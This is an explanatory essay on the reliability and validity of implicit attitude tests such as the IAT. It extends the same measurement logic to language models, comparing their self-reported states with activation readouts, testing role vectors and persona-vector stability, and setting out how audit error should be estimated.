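Suppose that two attitudes correlate at 0.60, and that the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80. The product of the reliabilities is 0.40 and its square root is 0.63, so the observed correlation will be 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.38. Even if the two attitudes were identical, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.63 except by chance. With reliabilities like these, a correlation of 0.38 between an IAT and a questionnaire therefore understates how closely the underlying attitudes are related.

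Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing an observed correlation by 0.63 to estimate the true one. This only works if they know the right reliabilities and the errors in the two tests are independent. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.70 would imply a true correlation of 1.11, which is impossible, so one of these assumptions would have to be wrong.

### Three explanations of a low correlation

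Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire about coffee and on a coffee IAT correlate at only 0.30. People may have two attitudes to coffee, one that they report and another that affects their reaction times. They may have a single attitude that the IAT measures very noisily. Or they may have a single attitude, and the IAT may mostly measure method variance, which here means consistent differences between people in something else, such as skill at switching between tasks.

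The correlation of 0.30 does not show which of these explanations is right. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed distinguishing between such explanations by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table. Suppose the researchers also measure attitudes to cycling, which are unrelated to attitudes to coffee, and add evaluative priming as a second indirect method. The invented figures below fill the most important cells of such a table.

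| Pair of scores | One attitude, random error | Two attitudes | One attitude, method variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee questionnaire and coffee IAT | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coffee IAT and coffee priming | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Coffee IAT and cycling IAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coffee IAT and the same IAT repeated | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All three columns assume that the attitude people report accounts for 90% of the variation in questionnaire scores. In the random-error column, the same attitude accounts for only 10% of the variation in scores on each indirect test, and the rest is random error. The correlation between the questionnaire and the IAT is then √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30.

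In the two-attitude column, a separate implicit attitude accounts for 40% of the variation in both the IAT and priming, and it correlates at 0.50 with the reported attitude. The correlation between self-report and the IAT is then 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.40), which is again 0.30. In the method-variance column, the reported attitude accounts for 10% of the variation in the IAT, and switching skill accounts for another 30%. The same skill affects the cycling IAT, so the two IATs correlate at 0.30 although the attitudes they measure are unrelated.

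Campbell and Fiske's main rule was that two measures of the same attribute should agree better than two measures of different attributes, even when the latter share a method. The method-variance column breaks this rule because the coffee IAT agrees with the cycling IAT exactly as well as with the coffee questionnaire.

When people retake an IAT, their two scores correlate at about 0.50, far above the 0.10 in the random-error column, which helps to rule out pure noise. Deciding between the other two columns depends on whether different indirect tests of the same attitude agree with each other. Even strong agreement would not settle the question, because the IAT and priming both use reaction times and could share method variance.

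Questionnaires have method variance too. People who want to look good may shift all their answers in the same direction, which would make questionnaires about unrelated subjects correlate.

### The case against a separate implicit attitude

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, argues that IATs and self-reports measure mostly the same attitudes, and that IATs do it badly. He gives these correlations from data that Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan had collected:

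| Subject | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

For all three subjects, the IAT agreed better with the self-rating than with priming, the other indirect test. If the two indirect tests measured a separate implicit attitude, they should have agreed better with each other than with the self-rating.

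This comparison is slightly biased against the two-attitude theory, because priming may be a noisy test, and noisy tests correlate weakly with other measures. We can allow for this by comparing the second and third columns, which both involve priming. For race, priming correlated more strongly with the IAT (0.24) than with the self-rating (0.15). The theory predicts this, but shared method variance would produce the same result. For politics, the two correlations were about the same.

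If the reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 from the earlier example applied here, the attenuation formula would correct the observed correlation of 0.63 for politics to an estimated true correlation of 1.00. The corrected estimates would be 0.49 for race and 0.21 for self-esteem.

Schimmack's main argument uses a structural equation model, which corrects for measurement error as the attenuation formula does, but uses all the correlations at once. The model treats an attitude as a latent variable, an unobserved cause of several scores, and estimates how strongly the latent variables correlate after removing error. Unlike the formula, it can also remove method variance if the researcher specifies which tests share a method. Schimmack finds that the explicit and implicit latent variables correlate very highly, and he estimates the correlation at 0.9 for politics. He concludes that raw scores correlate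 weakly because of error in the tests, not because of a hidden attitude.

*Willful Incompetence*, a 2025 post on Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, makes the same argument about newer data on race. Jordan Axt and colleagues had used four indirect tests, and the two that agreed best were both versions of the IAT. They took this as a sign that the IATs were the most valid. The post compares the two IATs to thermometers left in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with one in the shade but measure air temperature less accurately. When Schimmack added self-reports to the model, the latent variable behind the indirect tests correlated at about 0.8 with the one behind the self-reports.

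Some of Schimmack's other evidence is weaker. He cites a study in which more than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT and rated their warmth towards racial groups, each three times over six years. Their IAT scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.40 across occasions, but only at 0.17 to 0.20 with the warmth ratings. Schimmack attributes the difference to method variance in the IAT, but a stable implicit attitude would also produce it. In the coffee example, the last row is 0.40 under both explanations. The students took only one kind of indirect test, so their scores cannot distinguish between the two.

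### The replies

Vianello and Bar-Anan answered with a different model of the same data, in which implicit attitudes help predict behavior even after accounting for explicit ones. For past voting, their model gives implicit political attitudes a coefficient of 0.66 and explicit ones 0.10, while Schimmack's model gives 0.11 for implicit and 0.71 for explicit. This reversal is not very surprising, because when two latent variables correlate at 0.9, the data contain little information about which one is responsible for an outcome. A small change in the model's assumptions can then shift the larger coefficient from one variable to the other.

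Schimmack says his model is simpler and fits better. He also points out that in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, the political IAT loads negatively on the factor meant to represent what IATs have in common, and that they don't explain why. These are good reasons to prefer his model to theirs, but they don't show that it is correct, since models nobody has tried might fit just as well.

According to Schimmack, Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham replied that his findings were compatible with how many researchers already think about implicit evaluation. On this view, a person can have one attitude to coffee that shows in both a fast reaction and a considered answer. The IAT measures that attitude under time pressure, so researchers who hold this view would expect a high correlation between the latent variables.

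This seems the best reply available, because it doesn't depend on the choice of statistical model. It also leaves something for the IAT to measure. Two latent variables that correlate at 0.8 share 64% of their variance, so 36% is separate, and even at 0.9 the separate part is 19%. But making this reply means giving up the claim to reveal unconscious attitudes, as Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva did in their reply to Machery. Schimmack asks why anyone would use an IAT to measure what a cheaper questionnaire measures, and the answer depends on whether the separate part predicts anything.

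Work on narrower attitudes supports the defenders more directly. Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji (2021), in *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, gave 218 White Americans a standard race IAT and a new hair IAT, which used drawings of the same dark-skinned women with either straight or curly hair. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.28.

This limits how much method variance the tests can contain. If the tests shared only a skill such as task switching, and it affected both equally, that skill would account for 28% of the variation in each. Yet the odd and even trials correlated at 0.70 in the hair test and 0.66 in the race test. Each test therefore measured something fairly consistently that the other did not, and that general skill at IATs cannot explain. It could still be something other than an attitude, such as how easily a person tells the particular pictures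 apart.

For political attitudes, the IAT and the questionnaire probably measure nearly the same thing. The race IAT may capture something the questionnaire misses, but the correlations are too low to identify it. The self-esteem IAT agrees with neither self-ratings nor priming, so anyone who believes it detects implicit self-esteem has to explain why priming, another indirect test, does not.

### Asking a language model and reading its activations

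In the language-model study closest to this design, Martorell and Bianchi compared ratings with readouts in eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model that played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as fixing a tap. The other 40, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out one end of the four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity).

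After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They used a separate copy for each state, so a model's earlier ratings never appeared in its context.

The rating was the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If a model gives a 70% probability to 5 and 30% to 6, its rating is 5.3. Both ways of choosing a single digit had drawbacks. The model's most likely digit took only a few values, and a digit sampled from the model's probabilities varied more but followed the readouts less closely for three of the four states.

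They averaged the readout over the model's last response before the question, and took another after the question, at the token where the model was about to give its rating. For comparison, they took a readout from the original conversation without the question, at the token where the model was about to begin its next ordinary response.

Four states and eight models gave 32 combinations to test. In 13 of them, the readout taken before the question had a positive, statistically significant association with the rating of the same state. It explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation in those 13. The readout taken after the question had such an association in 19 combinations, and explained 13.6% of the variation in those. Both percentages are inflated because they include only the significant combinations. Across all 32, the readout explained 1.0% before the question and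 8.4% after it.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the weak associations found before the question. The strongest on average was for wellbeing, where an increase of one standard deviation in the readout went with an increase of 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. If we treat 0.11 as a correlation, the reliability of both measures would have to be as low as about 0.18 for the true correlation to be 0.60.

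A timing mismatch is a better candidate explanation, since the question was about "right now" and the readout came from the previous response. When Martorell and Bianchi asked how the model had felt while writing that response, the association with the earlier readout rose slightly for three of the states, but did not exceed 0.11 for any of them.

### What the question did to the readout

Asking a model to rate a state moved the readout of that state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the token where the next ordinary response began. If the ordinary readouts followed a bell curve, only about 1 in 500 would lie that far from the average. On average, the models' readouts shifted toward less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive states.

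The researchers also asked each model to rate the length of its last response, and the readouts moved about as far, and in the same direction, as they did after questions about feelings. The wellbeing readout fell by 2.8 standard deviations after the question about happiness and by 2.9 after the one about length. All the questions told the model to answer with only a number. The readout most likely responds to that format, rather than to any dislike of questions about feelings, perhaps because a model about to write a single digit is in a very different position from one about to write a paragraph.

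The rating was more closely associated with the readout after its own question than with the readout after a question about length (0.33 versus 0.07 for wellbeing). So the activations after the happiness question contain something specific to that question. But this is weak evidence that the model bases its rating on its own state. The readout comes from the token just before the rating, where the activations must already carry most of the information that determines the digit. If the model is about to give a high number for happiness, a direction that separates happy text from sad text may well detect that.

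The study's results can also be arranged as a multitrait-multimethod table, with the four states as the attributes and the ratings and readouts as the methods. If both methods measured the right state, the rating of focus should follow the readout of focus more closely than it follows the other three readouts. Ratings followed the readout of the same state most closely in 9 of 32 cases, barely more than the 8 expected from picking one of the four readouts at random. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the readout of wellbeing and only 0.03 with the readout of focus.

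Ratings of different states also correlated with each other more than the corresponding readouts did. The average correlation between two states was 0.23 for the ratings, compared with −0.10 for the readouts before the question and 0.02 for those after it. The clearest example is interest and focus, which had a correlation of 0.44 in the ratings and −0.02 in the readouts before the question. One possible reason is method variance. For instance, a model might rate every state higher when a conversation is going well.

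Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy "the assistant" and "the user" seemed. The models' ratings of their own happiness followed their ratings of the assistant (0.39) a little more closely than their ratings of the user (0.27). For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user. So at least part of a model's self-report may be a judgement of the whole conversation that any reader could make.

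Over ten turns, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the readout before the question fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same pattern. A developer who tracked only one of the two measures would conclude that the models were growing happier or less happy depending on which one they chose.

### An earlier result that pointed the other way

An earlier paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026), reported much closer agreement. In 40 conversations with LLaMA 3B, the correlations between the model's ratings and readouts taken before the question ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Random directions in the same activations gave correlations from −0.11 to 0.17. Martorell concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track a model's states. In the later study, the associations for the same model were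 between 0.01 and 0.06.

Some of the earlier correlation could have come from drift. If a model's ratings and readouts both rise as a conversation goes on, they will correlate across turns even if they are otherwise unrelated. The later analysis removed the average change over turns. But drift cannot explain all of the earlier correlation, because the earlier paper found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 at the first turn alone.

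The later study also used more conversations and calculated the directions differently, dividing each coordinate by its variance. Without a comparison that changes one difference at a time, we can't tell which mattered most. The later study deserves more weight because it covers more models and has more controls. But the results change so much with the method that they are a poor basis for a general claim about what language models can report.

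### Agreement between vectors for the same role

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, applied Campbell and Fiske's logic to six occupational roles, including a cashier and a lawyer who handles mergers, in one Qwen model and one Llama model. For each role, they had the model answer many questions twice, once under a system prompt assigning the role and once under the default prompt. They subtracted the default-prompt activations from the role-prompt activations for each question, then averaged the differences to get the role's vector.

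A vector for "lawyer" built from questions about law might only represent legal subject matter. So the researchers had the model answer the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from other fields. For each role, they built one vector from the 15 and another from the 75, then compared the two by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

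For convergent validity, the two vectors for the same role should be similar. For discriminant validity, they should be more similar than vectors for different roles. Both held when the models' answers were sampled with a normal amount of randomness:

| Model | Same role, different question sets | Different roles, different question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Llama | 0.77 | 0.55 |

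The researchers also included pairs of roles that are hard to tell apart. The mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much the same things but approach a question differently. Their vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, and every vector was still closest to the average for its own role. The main failure was in Llama, where only 10% of the cashier vectors built from other fields matched the right role in one setting.

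These are better tests than checking whether a direction separates the texts used to define it. They show that the vectors represent more than the subject of the questions. But the two "methods" are two sets of questions, and both produce a vector from activations under the same role prompt. An error common to all such vectors would affect both sets and could even increase their agreement.

The vectors for different roles overlap considerably. Between 36% and 84% of a role vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six, and the cosine of 0.55 between different roles in Llama is also rather high. Some of this overlap may reflect a real similarity between the roles, and some may come from the procedure, for example from replacing the model's default prompt with any role at all. The equivalent in the coffee example would be a correlation between the coffee and cycling IATs.

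A fuller test would add a method that does not use activations, such as asking the model which role it has or having people identify the role from its answers. It would also need to check whether the vectors affect the model's behavior, since the Llama vectors passed the existing tests but steering with them had little effect.

### What a gap does and does not justify

Suppose a model rates its wellbeing at 7 out of 10, but the readout from its activations is close to the average for sad text. The gap is a good reason not to substitute either score for the other. If it recurs across many conversations, and matching the wording and timing does not remove it, at least one score must depend on something other than wellbeing.

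A low correlation between a model's self-reports and a readout from its activations counts equally against both measures until there is other evidence about one of them. If the self-report is positive and the readout indicates unhappiness, the disagreement alone doesn't show that the model is hiding unhappiness or that the readout is wrong.

Martorell and Bianchi's study has evidence against both the model's self-reports and the readouts from its activations. The ratings of different states rise and fall together more than the readouts do, which suggests that they partly reflect the way the model answers rating questions. The readout of wellbeing drops sharply when someone asks about the length of a response, so it probably doesn't measure only wellbeing. People could use the low correlation between self-reports and readouts to dismiss whichever one they already trust less.

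A third measure can help, but only if it doesn't share a fault with one of the first two. Human ratings of how happy the model's responses sound could share a fault with the readout, because the prompts that defined the wellbeing direction told the models that happiness should "show mostly in phrasing and cadence". Readers would be judging the phrasing too, so their agreement with the readout might only confirm that both respond to cheerful wording.

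A third measure would be more useful if it were independent of both tone and numerical answers. Researchers could, for example, let the model choose whether to continue or end a conversation, and see whether its choices follow the rating or the readout. But they would need to decide in advance that a model with low wellbeing should end more conversations, which someone could reasonably dispute. A third measure is easier to choose for a trait such as sycophancy, because researchers can count how often the model agrees with users who are wrong.

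## Reliability and what one score says about one person or model

When a self-report and an indirect measure disagree about one person, the gap may be no larger than the day-to-day change in either score. To find out, we need to know how much measurement error each test has.

In a meta-analysis of 166 articles on indirect measures, Greenwald and Lai (2020) found that the IAT's reliability averaged 0.80 within a sitting (257 estimates) and 0.50 between sittings (58 estimates). Evaluative priming was much less reliable, at 0.53 and 0.26, while the affect misattribution procedure was about as reliable as the IAT, at 0.81 and 0.52.

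Together, the two IAT figures imply that about 20% of the variation in scores is noise within a sitting. Another 30% is consistent during the sitting but gone by the next one, perhaps because it came from tiredness or something on the person's mind. The remaining 50% lasts between sittings, but some of it reflects skill at switching between tasks rather than attitude.

Greenwald and colleagues report that the correlation between test and retest scores was about the same for people retested after the longest intervals as for people retested within two days. Each score therefore seems more likely to combine something durable with a disturbance specific to the day, since a steady drift in attitudes should make the correlation fall as the interval grows.

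### From a correlation to one person's score

A retest correlation describes a group. To say something about one person, psychologists convert it into a standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a person's score and the average they would get over many sittings:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose a group's D scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.50. The standard error of measurement is then 0.40 × √(1 − 0.50) = 0.28. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.55, so someone who scores 0.40 has an interval from −0.15 to 0.95.

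Project Implicit used to tell such a person that they had a moderate preference, but the interval around their score runs from a slight preference in the opposite direction to well past the cut-off for a strong preference. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, reproduce the website's feedback from January 2023 and note that Project Implicit has since stopped making these judgements.

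The standard deviation of 0.40 is an illustration, but real samples give similar results. In *Are we capturing individual differences*, Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025) gave a race IAT to 147 people, mostly young White women at a British university, and repeated it two to three weeks later. The standard deviation was 0.35 and the reliability 0.49, so the interval extends about 0.49 on each side.

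Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average on a second test. In that sample the average was 0.37, so a person who scored 0.65, just enough for the label "strong", should expect about 0.50 the second time.

Doctors handle a similar problem with blood pressure by measuring it several times, and Greenwald and colleagues recommend the same for the IAT. They report that the average of eight IATs, taken by the same people over two years, had a reliability of 0.89. Simple arithmetic predicts the same figure. A standard deviation of 0.40 gives a variance of 0.16, and half of that (0.08) is stable. Averaging eight tests divides the unstable half by eight, leaving 0.01, and 0.08 ÷ 0.09 = 0.89. The interval shrinks to about 0.20 on each side. But averaging preserves everything that is stable about the person, including their skill at switching tasks, so the score becomes more repeatable but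 no purer as a measure of attitude.

Few people take eight IATs. In a study by Matthew Nock and colleagues, the life-and-death version of the test predicted suicide attempts over the following six months. Greenwald and Lai nevertheless warn that a single test is too unreliable to justify using it to predict whether a particular patient is about to attempt suicide.

### How precise are six indirect tests?

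The standard error of measurement treats everyone's score as equally precise, although some people respond much more erratically than others. Cummins and Hussey instead calculated an interval for each person from that person's own responses.

Cummins and Hussey used data from 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit, who had taken various indirect tests about race, politics or self-esteem. They analysed the IAT, two shorter variants of it, evaluative priming, the affect misattribution procedure, and the go/no-go association task, in which people press a key for some combinations of categories and do nothing for others. Each test had between 6,000 and 7,300 usable completions.

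To compare tests with different scoring rules, they scored every test as the probability that a randomly chosen response from one condition is larger (slower, for instance) than a randomly chosen response from the other. A score of 0.50 means no difference. They then used bootstrapping, drawing a new set of trials at random from the person's actual trials, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. The spread of the scores after 2,000 rounds gives the interval.

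The IAT was the best of the six tests on most comparisons. The share of people whose interval excluded 0.50 was 12 percentage points higher for the IAT than for the brief IAT, 49 points higher than for the affect misattribution procedure, and 58 points higher than for priming. The IAT was also the best at telling two people apart. But Cummins and Hussey judged all six tests too imprecise to support conclusions about individuals.

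For the race IAT, they also calculated intervals in D scores at each of Project Implicit's old cut-offs. The last column below gives the wider intervals from the illustrative calculation above.

| D score | Former label | Interval from one person's trials | Interval from retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −0.38 to 0.38 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.15 | Slight | −0.21 to 0.51 | −0.40 to 0.70 |
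| 0.35 | Moderate | 0.02 to 0.68 | −0.20 to 0.90 |
| 0.65 | Strong | 0.36 to 0.94 | 0.10 to 1.20 |

The website would have told a person who scored zero that they had no preference, but they could have a moderate preference in either direction. A score of 0.65 is just high enough to rule out 0.35.

The intervals from Cummins and Hussey are narrower because all the trials came from one sitting. Resampling those trials measures how much the score depends on which trials the person got, but not how much it would change by next week. The standard-error formula gives a similar width, about 0.35 on each side, if we use the within-sitting reliability of 0.80. A claim about what someone is like in general needs the wider interval.

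Schimmack's intervals are wider still. According to Cummins and Hussey, he replaced reliability in the formula with an estimate of validity, so that anything other than the attitude counts as error, and found that a D of 0.30 had an interval from −0.51 to 1.11. This method is more ambitious, but its result depends on the accuracy of the validity estimate, which he and his critics disagree about.

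### The reliability paradox

Priming had some of the narrowest intervals in the study, 0.17 on the common scale compared with 0.21 for the IAT. But it was one of the worst tests for distinguishing between people, because their priming scores differed very little.

This illustrates what Craig Hedge and colleagues call the reliability paradox. Experimental psychologists prefer tasks that produce an effect in nearly everyone, and such tasks are often bad at ranking people. Suppose a Stroop task slows people by 100 milliseconds on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, or 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.20. A sample of 100 people would establish the average effect to within about 4 milliseconds, but their ranking would be mostly noise. If the true effects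 had a standard deviation of 40, the same measurement error would give a reliability of 0.80.

Pennington and colleagues had participants lift one finger while watching a hand on a screen lift either the same finger or a different one. A mismatch slowed them by an average of 27 milliseconds in the first session and 26 in the second. The average effect replicated closely, but the reliability of individual scores was only 0.29.

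The race IAT showed a milder version of the same pattern. Its average barely changed between sessions, from 0.37 to 0.36, while its reliability was 0.49. Two self-report measures of racial attitudes were more reliable, at 0.70 for relative warmth and 0.77 for stated preference, though this may be because people remembered their previous answers.

The paradox also shows that reliability depends on who takes the test as well as on the test itself. A political IAT should be more reliable among the general public than among delegates to a party conference, even if the standard error is the same in both groups, because the delegates' attitudes are more alike.

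Low reliability also weakens any correlation with other measures, as the attenuation formula implies. Researchers have raised the same concern about brain scans.

### Stable people or stable situations?

In 2017, Keith Payne and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the IAT's low retest correlation. According to Greenwald and Lai, they argued that most of the systematic variation in implicit bias comes from situations, which could be as brief as meeting a Black experimenter or as lasting as living in a particular place. On this account, known as the "bias of crowds", an IAT score mainly shows which associations a person's surroundings are bringing to mind.

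Their main evidence was that White respondents' average race IAT scores in each US state were very stable over ten years. Individual residents' scores are less stable than these averages, which seems odd unless the bias is a feature of the place.

But averaging would make state scores stable even if bias belonged entirely to individuals. Say each state has 10,000 respondents, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of a state's average is then 0.004. If the true state averages have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the reliability of the measured averages is 0.96, although a single person's score has a reliability of 0.50. We therefore cannot infer from the stability of the averages whether situations or people are responsible.

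Other evidence suggests that people differ in a lasting way. The reliability of 0.89 for an average of eight tests would be impossible if nothing about a person's scores persisted for two years. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers concluded in 2020 that the IAT is a noisy measure of a stable property of individuals, and Greenwald and colleagues agree. Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen asked more than 100,000 people about 95 topics and found that people's own reported attitudes predicted their IAT scores, while their views of what others think did not. This counts against the idea that the IAT mostly measures what people know about their culture.

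None of this evidence fully refutes Payne, who counts living somewhere as being in a situation. Someone who keeps the same town, job and family for two years could get stable scores because their situation has barely changed. A better test would be to follow people who move and check whether their scores shift towards the average of the new place.

Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) point out that criticism of the IAT's retest stability partly depends on the assumption that the test is meant to measure a stable difference between people. If what the test measures changes from day to day, an accurate test would give different scores on different days. The 30% of variation that is consistent within a sitting but not between sittings could include such changes. But defending the IAT this way means accepting that a single score describes a person only at the time of the test, while visitors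 to Project Implicit wanted to learn about themselves more generally.

### What would count as retesting a language model?

A language model given the same text twice will produce the same activations, apart from tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. A readout's retest correlation would therefore be close to 1.00, but that wouldn't show that the readout measures a trait, because a score based on the number of commas in the text would be just as repeatable.

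The variation comes from conditions that the researcher could reasonably have chosen differently. The same question can be worded in many ways, and the model can write a different response each time if its answers are sampled at random. The readout also depends on the subject of the conversation and the point at which the researcher takes it. Martorell and Bianchi's wellbeing readout fell by nearly three standard deviations when they asked the model to rate its happiness. Readouts also vary with the layer, the tokens averaged over, and the prompts that define the direction.

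An error estimate covers only the conditions that the researcher varied. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, a framework for estimating how much variance each condition contributes. Researchers can then calculate the error for whatever combination of conditions they want to generalize over.

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate a model's average sycophancy readout in ordinary use, on a scale from 0 to 100. The readout has a standard deviation of 2 points between sets of questions, 6 between conversation topics, and 5 between equally reasonable ways of building the direction. If the auditor uses ten sets of questions on one topic with one direction, and calculates the standard error from the variation between the ten results, it will be about 2 ÷ √10, or 0.6 points. The true standard error is √(4/10 + 36 + 25), or 7.8 points,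 because the audit has only one topic and one direction, and either could be unrepresentative.

If the auditor used ten topics and five directions, the standard error would be √(4/10 + 36/10 + 25/5), or 3.0 points. That is larger than the 0.6 reported in the first audit, but the second audit would be much more accurate.

Researchers can hold some conditions fixed if they limit their conclusions to those conditions. An auditor who draws conclusions only about medical conversations can leave out other topics. If a developer always uses one layer and one direction, an audit of that tool can keep them fixed. But if the claim is that the model itself is sycophantic, another equally reasonable direction should give about the same result.

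A response of 500 tokens yields 500 readouts, but they all come from one answer to one question. Treating them as independent observations would give a very narrow interval, for the same reason that resampling the trials of a single IAT does.

### What a stable readout has to show

Ma and colleagues measured stability more systematically than most researchers have. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, locates a model's neutral responses between responses that exaggerate a trait and responses that suppress it. They applied it to the Big Five traits in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten sets of prompts that varied the questions and ten that varied the instructions about which character to play.

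For comparison, they used two personality questionnaires and a method in which GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's free-form answers. The readout had the smallest standard deviation of the four methods for every trait, in every model and with both kinds of change. These are the standard deviations for Qwen-2.5-7B when the questions changed, leaving out the longer of the two questionnaires:

| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | Rated answers | Readout |
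|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 10.5 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 5.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 18.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The rated answers are the fairer comparison, because Ma and colleagues varied the prompts for them in the same way as for the readout. With this comparison, the readout's advantage for neuroticism shrinks from 18.1 versus 0.8 to 2.9 versus 0.8, and its advantage for agreeableness disappears. The readout was also not always very stable. Its standard deviation for extraversion in Mistral-7B was 5.9, compared with 24.9 for the rated answers.

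A small standard deviation is useful only if the score still reflects real differences. On the 50-item questionnaire, Qwen averaged 45 for neuroticism and Mistral 20. On the readout, they averaged 36.5 and 35.2. The 25-point gap on the questionnaire is a little larger than the expected standard deviation of the difference between two scores, which is about 20. The 1.3-point gap on the readout is a little smaller than the corresponding standard deviation of about 1.6. The readout's stability therefore did not make it better at distinguishing the two models on neuroticism. It did on openness, where the gap was more than six times the expected standard deviation on the readout, compared with 1.7 times on the questionnaire.

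A stable score isn't necessarily accurate either. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the rated answers and the readout were both fairly repeatable, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 1.1, but the answers averaged 12 and the readout 32. The same judge supplied both the ratings and the end points of the readout's scale.

Ma and colleagues varied only the prompts, so their standard deviations leave out any variation due to the judge or the layer. They mostly tested single exchanges, so a developer who wants to know how sycophantic a model will score after fifty turns of conversation would need a different experiment. They also did not cover other languages or models that use tools. They restricted the neutral point to the range between the two extremes. If a model's neutral responses lay beyond either extreme, the method would place them at that end of the scale and hide the variation. They describe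 their main claim as a reduction in variance across prompts, and their results support it.

### Why one model has no retest correlation

Pennington and colleagues calculated reliability as the variance between participants divided by the sum of that variance, the variance between sessions, and the error variance. An auditor who examines only one model cannot calculate this fraction, however many prompts they use, because they have no variance between models to measure.

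The auditor could add other models, but the reliability would then depend on which ones. Suppose the readout has a standard error of 3 points, as in the more thorough audit above, so its error variance is 9. Among versions of one model whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1, its reliability would be 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10. Among a varied collection of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 9, it would be 81 ÷ (81 + 9) = 0.90. The uncertainty about the audited model is 3 points in both cases. A researcher studying people can name a population, such as adults in Britain, and sample from it. It is hard to say what population a handful of language models would represent, especially when many share training data or descend from the same base model.

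The standard error of measurement carries over much better, because it refers to a single score. For example, a developer might decide not to release any model with a sycophancy readout above 60. If a model scores 64 with a standard error of 3, the 95% interval runs from about 58 to 70, so the developer cannot yet be confident that the model is over the limit. Testing it on more topics would help more than running the same prompts again.

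A correlation does make sense when the developer wants to rank conversations rather than models, for example to choose which ones a person should review. The conversations take the place of the participants. The developer could build the direction twice from separate sets of prompts, score the same thousand conversations with each version, and correlate the scores. If the correlation were only 0.50, many of the conversations chosen for review would change if the developer used the other set of prompts.

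## How well indirect measures predict behaviour

Psychologists can test whether the IAT predicts behaviour without agreeing on what it measures, and they have done so in hundreds of studies. In a typical study, White participants take a race IAT, and the researcher correlates their scores with how far from a Black person they choose to sit.

### Three meta-analyses

Greenwald and three colleagues combined 122 research reports with 14,900 participants in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009). On average, IAT scores correlated at 0.274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Self-reports correlated at 0.361, which accounts for about 13%, but their correlations varied much more between studies and were weaker on socially sensitive topics. For behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT was the better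 predictor, with a correlation of 0.236 compared with 0.117 for self-reports.

Four years later, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Discrimination*, used many of the same studies but estimated the correlation for Black–White IATs at only 0.148 and called the tests poor predictors. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attributed most of the difference to the two teams' rules for which correlations to include.

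The 2009 team included a correlation only if there was a reason to expect it to be positive. For example, an IAT linking Black people with athletics and White people with academic work should predict how people judge a Black student's academic ability. A general test of racial preference would not necessarily predict that judgement, so the team left that correlation out. Oswald's team included any correlation where the behaviour "arguably measured some form of discrimination".

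The 100 correlations that both teams used in the same form averaged 0.26. Oswald's team also counted 52 that the 2009 rule would exclude, and these averaged 0.03. When Greenwald and his co-authors applied the 2009 rule to Oswald's data, the average for Black–White IATs rose to 0.20, fairly close to the original 0.236.

The rule matters most for 33 correlations, averaging −0.02, between a race IAT and how people treated or judged a White person. Researchers mostly hadn't expected the IAT to predict such behaviour, and 20 of the 33 did not appear in the original papers. But a D score depends as much on a person's reactions to White faces as to Black ones, so it ought to predict something about how they treat White people. Greenwald and his co-authors concede that the lack of expectation "has no strong theoretical basis". Leaving these correlations out removes a case where the test seems to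 have failed to predict behaviour.

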